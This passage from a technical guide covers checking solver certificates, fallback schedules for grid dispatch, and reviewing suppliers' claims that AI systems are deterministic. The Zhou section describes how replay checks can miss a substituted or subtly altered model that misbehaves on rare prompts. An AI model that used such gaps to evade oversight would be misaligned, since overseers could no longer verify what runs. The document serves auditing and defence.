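| 6 | Contradiction | 5, 3, 4 | Line 5 makes x1 true, and line 3 then makes x2 true, which contradicts line 4. |

These two lines are enough even if the formula also contains 20 irrelevant variables and the solver spent most of its time on them. A solver that recorded every step of a bad search would produce a much longer certificate, so checking time can vary as much as search time.

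For SAT, checking an answer now takes little time. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that checking an LRAT certificate has become faster than solving the formula with CaDiCaL. The main tracks of the annual SAT competition have required certificates for several years. Stronger guarantees take more processor time. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) describes a way to turn certificates into theorems for the proof assistant Lean. On one 276-megabyte example, this took about 15 times as much processor time as the fastest verified checker.

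A checker can have bugs too. Philipp found defects in three proof checkers, including the widely used drat-trim, and cases where solvers, including Z3, wrongly reported "no solution". One remedy is to prove the checker correct, which is practical because a checker is much smaller than a solver. In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote the checkers and their proofs, while a person reviewed only the specifications. The project also extended Z3 to write certificates, and its checkers accepted them for all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages.

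An overseer should ask whether a certificate contains any steps that the checker accepts without verifying. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) describes a program that adds such steps while searching for every solution to a puzzle. The steps are clauses that rule out the solutions already found, and the program marks them as "trusted" in the certificate, so someone has to justify them separately.

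### Certificates for optimization

VeriPB is a certificate format for pseudo-Boolean problems, in which every variable is 0 or 1 and the constraints are linear inequalities. Its rules include adding inequalities together and dividing one by a whole number, rounding up. For example, suppose at least one of any two of three guards must be on duty:

x + y ≥ 1, y + z ≥ 1, x + z ≥ 1

Adding these gives 2x + 2y + 2z ≥ 3. Dividing by 2 and rounding up gives x + y + z ≥ 2, so every roster needs at least two guards, and a roster with two is optimal.

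Checking real VeriPB certificates can take far longer than finding the answer. In *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)*, Vandesande, Coll and Bogaerts (2025) modified a leading solver for MaxSAT, the optimization version of SAT, to write these certificates. Writing the certificate made the median run 19% longer, but a tenth of the runs took more than 4.61 times as long. The checker accepted 485 of 695 certificates and ran out of time or memory on the rest. At the median, checking took about 43 times as long as solving, which Vandesande and colleagues consider too slow for practical use. They expect that a new checker and certificates with more hints will reduce the gap.

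Checking can have two stages. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) uses VeriPB to fill in the details of each step, then passes the result to CakePB, a formally verified checker.

An overseer can check the feasibility and optimality of a MIP solution separately. Checking feasibility is easy, since a program only has to round the whole-number variables and substitute the plan into every constraint. With exact arithmetic, this also catches a plan in which a numerical tolerance lets a "closed" factory make ten items.

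To prove that a plan is optimal, we must show that no feasible plan costs less. In the utility example, L large units and S small ones must satisfy 5L + 3S ≥ 12, and the cost is 8L + 6S. The plan with two large units and one small one supplies 13 megawatts and costs 22. Three cases cover all the alternatives.

| Case | Why the cost is at least 22 |
| --- | --- |
| L is 3 or more | The large units alone cost at least 24. |
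| L is 2 | They supply 10 megawatts, so the plan needs at least one small unit, for a total of at least 16 + 6 = 22. |
| L is 1 or less | Doubling the demand constraint gives 10L + 6S ≥ 24, so the cost is at least 24 − 2L, which is at least 22. |

A real certificate has the same structure, with a bound for each part of the search tree. Checking one bound is quick. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time grows in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the numbers. But there may be millions of bounds to check.

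*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a solver that can write such certificates in the VIPR format, with an overhead no greater than the solving time. The certificates cover only the problem that remains after presolving, the stage in which the solver simplifies the input. An operator can check the final plan against the original file, but the claim that no better plan exists still depends on correct presolving.

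The size of certificates is another obstacle. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) divided a hard mathematical problem into 38 parts, and the certificates for those parts took up 14 gigabytes. Earlier researchers estimated that a certificate for a single run would exceed a terabyte, too much for the checker. No certificate covers the division itself, so a reader has to trust that the 38 parts together make up the whole problem.

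An operator with a deadline can often settle for proof that a plan is close to optimal. If a run stops with a gap of 0.5%, a certificate for its lower bound proves that the plan is within 0.5% of the best. The operator might check that the plan is feasible before using it and check the bound, which takes longer, afterwards. Neither check determines which of several equally good plans the solver returns.

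### Wrong models and missing answers

A certificate shows that an answer is right for the problem in the file, which may not be the problem the operator meant to solve. If someone enters a demand of 10 megawatts instead of 12, the solver can return two large units at a cost of 16, with a valid proof that nothing cheaper supplies 10 megawatts. The certificate can also be valid for the wrong problem if the model omits a power line's capacity.

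Errors can also enter between the model and the certificate. Philipp found an SMT solver whose proofs were valid but refuted a different problem from the one it was given. The checker should therefore read the original file rather than the solver's copy. To test the model, the operator can run it on past days for which the right decision is known, and ask people who know the power stations to look for plans that satisfy every constraint but would not work in practice. Philipp reviews and tests specifications to look for errors, but accepts that neither method can prove a specification correct.

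A certificate also can't help when the solver produces no answer. In program verification, the safe response to a timeout is usually to treat the program as unproved and not release it. A grid operator still needs a schedule, so there has to be a fallback. For a schedule due in 15 minutes, the procedure might be:

1. Before starting the solver, adapt yesterday's plan to today's demand, and check that it satisfies every constraint.
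2. Give the solver ten minutes, and save the best plan it finds.
3. Check that plan against the original constraints.
4. If it passes and costs less than the fallback, use it. Otherwise use the fallback, and record why.

If the fallback passes its check in step 1, the operator will have a valid plan at the deadline whatever path the search takes. The overseer then needs to know how often the operator will use the fallback and how much it will cost. If it costs 3% more than the solver's plan and the operator uses it on 2% of days, the average cost rises by about 0.06%.

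The larger risk is that the solver and the fallback fail on the same day. A severe heatwave could make the problem harder to solve and also raise demand too much for a small change to yesterday's plan to meet. The operator should test the fallback on days when the solver missed its limit, and decide in advance who will take over if neither plan passes. The rule that chooses between the plans should be simple enough to test on every combination of its inputs, because it has to work when the solver fails.

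## Writing and reviewing an assurance argument that cites determinism

Suppliers of AI systems for finance, engineering and other regulated work often cite determinism as a reason to trust their products. A reviewer has to find out what the supplier repeated, how often and on which inputs, and decide whether that evidence supports the supplier's conclusion. The laws and standards suppliers cite often require something other than repeatable output.

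### What laws and standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applicants, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects. Neither article requires a system to repeat its output bit for bit. An investigator can replay a run from the log only if the log identifies the input, the program version and the settings. A system whose outputs vary a little could still perform consistently enough to comply with Article 15, and a perfectly repeatable one could fail to comply because rewording its input makes it much less accurate.

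These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

In aviation, the Act takes effect through the rules of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article that quotes the agency, lists technical robustness, explainability and human oversight among their main elements. According to Unmanned Airspace, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. A supplier that cites the specifications should therefore say whether it means the draft or an adopted version.

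EASA has long treated predictability and robustness as separate problems. Slides that NASA produced in 2021 list EASA's main concerns about machine learning. One is a lack of predictability and explainability due to the models' statistical nature and complexity, and another is the lack of a guarantee of robustness. Making a model's runs repeatable does not make the model less complex, so much of the first concern remains.

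A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. It opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, the committee told a meeting at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE set a target of June 2027 for companion reports, including one on reinforcement learning. As with EASA's specifications, it matters which version an assurance argument cites.

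Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, write that the FAA requires deterministic execution of flight-critical software. They cite a 2010 SAE International publication, not an FAA regulation, so a supplier would need to find the requirement itself. They also mention mandatory response times for computers in nuclear reactors. In fields like these, "deterministic" often means that the software responds within a fixed time whatever the input. Proving such a limit is much stronger than showing that runs repeat, because the limit also covers new inputs.

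### Developers' claims

*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) offers a way to make AI agents repeatable enough for regulated work such as auditing. These agents are language models that carry out tasks in several steps by calling software tools. Dhage's control program fixes the order of the steps, allows one tool at each step and rejects any plan that doesn't follow a set format. In tests of two models on two tasks, with 100 runs of each combination, three combinations repeated exactly in every run and the fourth in 98 runs, though the paper's opening summary gives all four a perfect score.

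These 400 runs cover only two inputs, a portfolio of 12 loans and a contract with 10 clauses. They are good evidence that the control program makes those two jobs repeatable, but they don't show how the agent would handle another portfolio. Part of the improvement also comes from the program logging a standard version of the agent's plan instead of the model's own wording, so differences in wording no longer count. That is reasonable if only the steps matter, but a reviewer needs to know about it.

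A claim of determinism may cover only part of a system. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), which proposes safety rules for AI agents, supplies a program that regenerates its reported counts. Language models labelled the cases in one of its test sets, and the program reuses their saved labels. Rerunning the program therefore confirms the counting but not the labelling. The exact model versions and settings used for the labelling were unavailable.

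*Insuring Every Action* (2026) compares insurance terms for AI agents by replaying the same events under each set of terms. It says that a failure of determinism would invalidate those comparisons, because any difference might come from the replay rather than the terms. But its full test for bit-for-bit equality was still to come, and it relied on tests of individual components. Such tests can miss differences that arise only when the components run together, for example because of thread timing.

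### Whether verification needs reproducibility

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, argues that without reproducibility it is impossible to verify an AI agent's behaviour by software alone. The argument concerns fraud in which a supplier gets approval for one model, runs an altered one in service, and signs its output with valid credentials. To detect this, a checker runs the approved model again on recorded inputs and compares the results with the signed output. This check fails if the approved model gives a completely different answer each time, because the results could then differ even if the supplier had not altered the model.

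This is right about replay checks, but "behaviour" here means which model ran, not whether its output was safe. An approved model with a dangerous flaw will reproduce the flaw and pass the check. Overseers can also establish which model ran without repeating the run. Zhou's framework accepts evidence from secure hardware or a cryptographic proof of the whole computation. An overseer who only wants to know whether a schedule meets demand can check the schedule itself.

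Zhou also derives a limit on how much a substitute model could differ without detection. If it passes the comparison on n independent prompts drawn from actual use, then with confidence 1 − α it would fail on at most this share of such prompts:

1 − α^(1/n)

At 99% confidence, the limit is about 9% for 50 prompts and 2.3% for 200. A model altered to misbehave on one prompt in 1,000 would still pass a test of 200 prompts 82% of the time.

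The comparison must also distinguish between models. For prose, Zhou sets the pass mark at a character-level similarity of 0.10, but outputs from different providers have an average similarity of 0.114, so this measure alone could accept a substituted model. The full method adds three other measures.

Zhou also shows that when agents work in a chain, one agent whose run nobody can replay prevents verification of everything after it, because later replays confirm only that each agent correctly handled the input it received. Likewise, replaying a solver such as a dispatch optimizer, which decides how much each power station should produce, does not verify the demand forecast it received from another program.

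### Alternatives that a fixed output can hide

In *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), bitwise determinism is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for the stability that matters in language models. It isn't necessary because a model that samples its answers at random can still have steady rates of success and failure, much as a series of coin tosses has a predictable total. It isn't sufficient because the single answer that a fixed setting produces may be harmless even though the model gives harmful alternatives a real probability. If each independent sample is harmful with probability q, the chance that at least one of k samples is harmful is

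1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 1% and 16 samples, this is 15%.

The formula is sound, and it matters wherever users can ask for another answer or the operator may change the settings. If the operator uses the exact fixed setting the supplier tested, the harmful alternatives will not appear for that prompt, though rewording the prompt may produce them. The settings in the test should therefore match those in use.

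The size of the effect in practice is less certain. Joshi and colleagues present figures in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill gives a harmful answer to 3% of attack prompts with the fixed setting, and at least one harmful answer to 28% of them when it produces eight samples. They describe these results as simulations. Eight samples also give the model eight chances to fail. If every prompt were equally risky, a rate of 4% per sample, barely above the 3% for the fixed setting, would be enough to produce the 28%.

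A fixed seed can hide bad outcomes in a solver too, because a seed that works well on one day's data may work badly on another's.

### What has to repeat

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, splits reproducibility into four targets:

- Today's system gives the same decision every time.
- Today's system gives the decision that is on record from the past.
- The steps that mattered to the decision repeat.
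- The full record of the run repeats word for word.

A supplier can meet the first target and miss the others. Han gave 32 invented financial cases to a single agent and to a chain of ten agents, all using the same small language model at temperature zero. Each arrangement made the same decisions in all five runs, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. A supplier could truthfully claim perfect reproducibility for either arrangement, but that claim would not help a bank choose between them.

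The second target can fail even if the operator changes nothing. Han compared four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. The second release gave the same decisions as the first, but agreement with the first then fell to 29 of the 32 cases. The experiment shows that past decisions can become unrecoverable, though three changes in 32 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 25%. A later model, Claude Opus 5, rejects requests that set the temperature to zero, so a bank that relied on this setting can't use it with that model.

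Repeatable decisions can also be a sign of trouble. Han lengthened the chain of agents without fixing the settings that control randomness. Average agreement between runs was 75% with five agents and 87.5% with forty. But with forty agents the system escalated all eight money-laundering alerts, although shorter chains had cleared some of them. Han did not establish which alerts deserved escalation, so the decisions may not have become worse. Still, a program that escalates every alert would be 100% reproducible and useless for sorting them.

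Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistency has the same limitation. An agent that succeeds on a task with probability p scores (2p − 1)², so an agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds. The researchers therefore measure robustness, predictability and safety separately. By predictability they mean how well an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success, which is narrower than an overseer's ability to forecast the agent's behaviour.

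*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) shows that comparing only an agent's final decisions can miss important differences in its steps. One agent repeated its decision in all three runs on 84% of data-error cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, it decided in all three runs to quarantine a record with a negative price, but only the first run included a call to escalate the matter to a person.

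### Repeatable and wrong

*From Question to Evidence* (Bray, Green and colleagues, 2026) proves exact replay for a data-analysis system in which a language model interprets the user's question and a fixed program then calculates the answer. If the interpretation, data, programs and numerical rules stay the same, the program's first step gives the same result each time. Each later step then receives the same input and gives the same result, so the final answer is also the same.

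The proof is simple and convincing, but it covers only what happens after the model has interpreted the question. Bray and colleagues, who work at a software company that would benefit from the claim, state clearly that replay does not make an answer correct. The model may have misinterpreted the question, the data may be incomplete, or the approved program may be wrong.

In Bray and colleagues' experiment, for example, a language model wrote a query to count certain incidents, and in five runs the query gave the right number, 17. On a database with no such incidents, however, it returned nothing instead of zero. Repeating the query on the original data, however many times, would not have revealed this fault. Bray and colleagues found it by running each query unchanged on four new versions of the database.

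Their own system passed all 110 of its runs, but the runs covered only 11 tasks, each presented in two ways and run five times each way. Even if the tasks were a random sample of users' questions, 11 successes would only support a failure rate below 24%, with 95% confidence. Counting all 110 runs as independent would lower that bound to 2.7%, which is far too optimistic.

### What replay is good for

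If a dispatch optimizer overloads a power line on Tuesday, investigators need good records to replay the run and examine each step. In *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), an AI auditor tried to reconstruct 44 decisions about trading strategies. It reconstructed all 44 when the records were organised by stage, but none when the same files weren't. The auditor had a limited number of lookups, so a patient person might have done better with the disorganised files. The replays also reused a language model's saved proposals, so investigators can sometimes reconstruct a decision without rerunning every part of the system.

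Replay makes debugging easier because developers can reproduce a fault, change one thing at a time and see what happens. With a sensitive solver, though, almost any change to the code may send the search down another path. The test case may then stop triggering the fault even though it is still in the program.

For regression tests, developers run the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs. If each version repeats its own runs exactly, the update must have caused any difference between their outputs. A new solver version often takes a different search path for harmless reasons, so a bit-for-bit comparison will raise many false alarms. Developers should also compare plan cost and running time, and check whether each plan meets its constraints.

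Repeatability can help detect tampering. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes a workflow that recorded 61 hashes before an AI system generated any designs. The hashes covered the specifications, material data, analysis plans and solver program, so a later change to any of these would have changed its hash. Replay extends this protection to the results, since rerunning the solver would expose a schedule edited by hand. The method fails if someone who tampers with the files or results can also change the stored hashes, and it can't reveal a fault that was in the files from the start.

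A second assessor can also rerun an audit and confirm the first assessor's figures without taking them on trust. This settles disputes about what the test results were. But the rerun uses only the inputs the first assessor chose, so the second assessor should add some new ones.

### From one input to another

None of these uses requires a forecast. It is a mistake to argue from "the same input gives the same output" to "we know what the output will be on a new input". For the controller with 20 on-off sensors, testing one input a million times would leave the results for the other 1,048,575 inputs unknown.

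To support a claim about a new input, the supplier needs more than determinism, such as a rehearsal on that exact input, a proof that covers every input, evidence that similar inputs give similar results, or a random sample of inputs from actual use. The reviewer should assess this additional support, because the conclusion depends on it.

According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), a claim that something bad will never happen covers every input and every number of steps, so one bad run disproves it, but good runs on some of the inputs can't prove it. The paper also shows that no general rule for when to stop testing can guarantee, for every program, that finding no violations by then means the program is safe. It may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe, or to estimate how often it fails.

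### A worked review

Suppose an optimizer must produce a new dispatch schedule every 15 minutes and finish each one within 10 minutes. Its supplier writes: "The optimizer is deterministic. In 1,000 test runs it produced the same schedule every time, in about four minutes. Operators can therefore rely on it to meet the deadline."

The reviewer asks for the test records and finds that all 1,000 runs used the data from one afternoon in May. The runs are strong evidence of repeatability on that input. If they were independent, we can say with 95% confidence that the chance of a run differing from the usual result is below 0.3% on that machine under similar loads.

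As evidence about meeting the deadline, however, the 1,000 runs count as one observation because they all had the same input. Even if the supplier had chosen that afternoon at random, one success would rule out only miss rates above 95%.

The reviewer therefore asks for a test on 300 fresh inputs. The supplier picks them at random from the past year's 35,040 intervals, leaving out any that its developers used to tune the optimizer, and runs each one once on the operator's own server under normal load. All 300 runs meet the deadline. Zhou's formula for replay checks applies here too. With n = 300 and 95% confidence, it gives

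1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

The miss rate is therefore below about 1%, with 95% confidence, for inputs of the kind the supplier sampled. If one of the 300 runs had missed the deadline, the limit would have been about 1.6%. Dropping that input or rerunning it with another seed would not have justified a lower limit.

Random selection is essential because three hundred consecutive intervals would cover just over three days, probably with similar weather and demand. In the worst case, each day would count as a single observation, and three successes would support only the claim that the miss rate is below 63%.

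The reviewer also has to decide whether a 1% miss rate is good enough. At 96 schedules a day, it would mean about one late schedule every day. To show with the same confidence that the optimizer misses no more than one deadline a year, the supplier would need about 105,000 independent inputs without a miss, which is three years of operation. Few buyers can wait that long, so the argument also needs a tested fallback for late schedules.

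A low overall miss rate can hide a serious weakness. If heatwaves account for 0.9% of intervals and the optimizer misses the deadline in every one of them, its overall miss rate could still be below 1%. A random sample of 300 intervals would include no heatwave intervals about 7% of the time. The reviewer should ask for a separate test on data from as many different heatwaves as possible, because intervals from the same heatwave are likely to be alike.

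The supplier then solves each of the 300 inputs again in 20 different orders. All 6,000 runs meet the deadline, and the supplier claims a miss rate below 0.05%. This inference is wrong because the 20 versions of an input share whatever makes it easy or hard. Suppose 0.5% of real inputs are so hard that the optimizer misses the deadline in any order. A random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 22% of the time, and all 6,000 runs could then succeed even though the true miss rate was ten times the limit the supplier claimed.

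Statisticians often allow for such overlap by calculating an effective number of observations. For N runs in groups of m, it is roughly

N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group. With N = 6,000 and m = 20, this gives 6,000 if reorderings of an input are unrelated and 300 if they always succeed or fail together. At ρ = 0.5 it gives about 571. Since no run missed the deadline, the supplier has no way to estimate ρ from the misses, and the reviewer should count 300.

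The reorderings are still useful as a test of stability. Suppose each input's running times stay within 20% of one another for 294 inputs, but range from one to nine minutes for the other six. No run is late, but for those six inputs the margin depends on the arbitrary order in which the power stations are listed. If an update to the operator's data system changes that order, the supplier should repeat the test on fresh inputs.

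The supplier could now replace the original claim with a much weaker one that the operator can plan around: "On 300 intervals chosen at random from the past year, this version of the optimizer met the ten-minute deadline every time on the operator's server. With 95% confidence, it will miss the deadline on fewer than about 1% of similar intervals. On six of the 300, the running time depended heavily on the order of the data. We have not yet tested heatwaves separately. The operator will use a checked fallback plan if a schedule is late."

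### Matching claims to evidence

The 1,000 identical runs would have been good evidence for a different claim. The table lists the evidence a reviewer should expect for each claim that suppliers commonly make about a deterministic system.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| The system repeats its runs exactly. | Matching answers and logs from repeated runs, on every machine and under the loads expected in service |
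| Investigators can reconstruct a past decision. | The saved input, program, settings and outside responses, and a successful trial on an old case |
| The approved program is the one in use. | Matching hashes of the program and its settings, or replays on inputs that the supplier did not choose |
| Small changes to the input have small effects. | Equivalent variants and small real changes, tested on many inputs, with a measure of how much the answers differ |
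| The system will usually meet its deadline on new inputs. | A random sample from actual use, the number of misses, and the conditions that the sample covers |
| No output will ever break a stated requirement. | A proof for every permitted input, or a reliable check that blocks any output that breaks the requirement |
| This particular answer is correct. | An independent check or certificate, and evidence that the model describes the real problem |
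| The system complies with a standard. | The clause, the version and its current status, with evidence for what the clause requires |

Some signs of a weak argument are visible before the reviewer has examined any test data:

- It gives the number of runs but not the number of different inputs.
- It uses "deterministic", "consistent" and "predictable" as if they meant the same thing.
- It reports results for one seed and doesn't explain who chose that seed, or how.
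- It leaves out timeouts, retries or runs that the supplier considered invalid.
- It reports perfect agreement without showing that the system gives different answers to different cases. In Khatchadourian's experiment, the software recorded a default decision whenever it couldn't find one in the agent's reply, so some of the agreement may have come from repeated defaults.
- It doesn't explain what the operator should do if the claim turns out to be false.

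A reviewer with doubts can pick 30 recent inputs at random, without telling the supplier in advance, and ask to watch the system process them. If the system fails on one input in ten, the reviewer will see at least one failure about 96% of the time.
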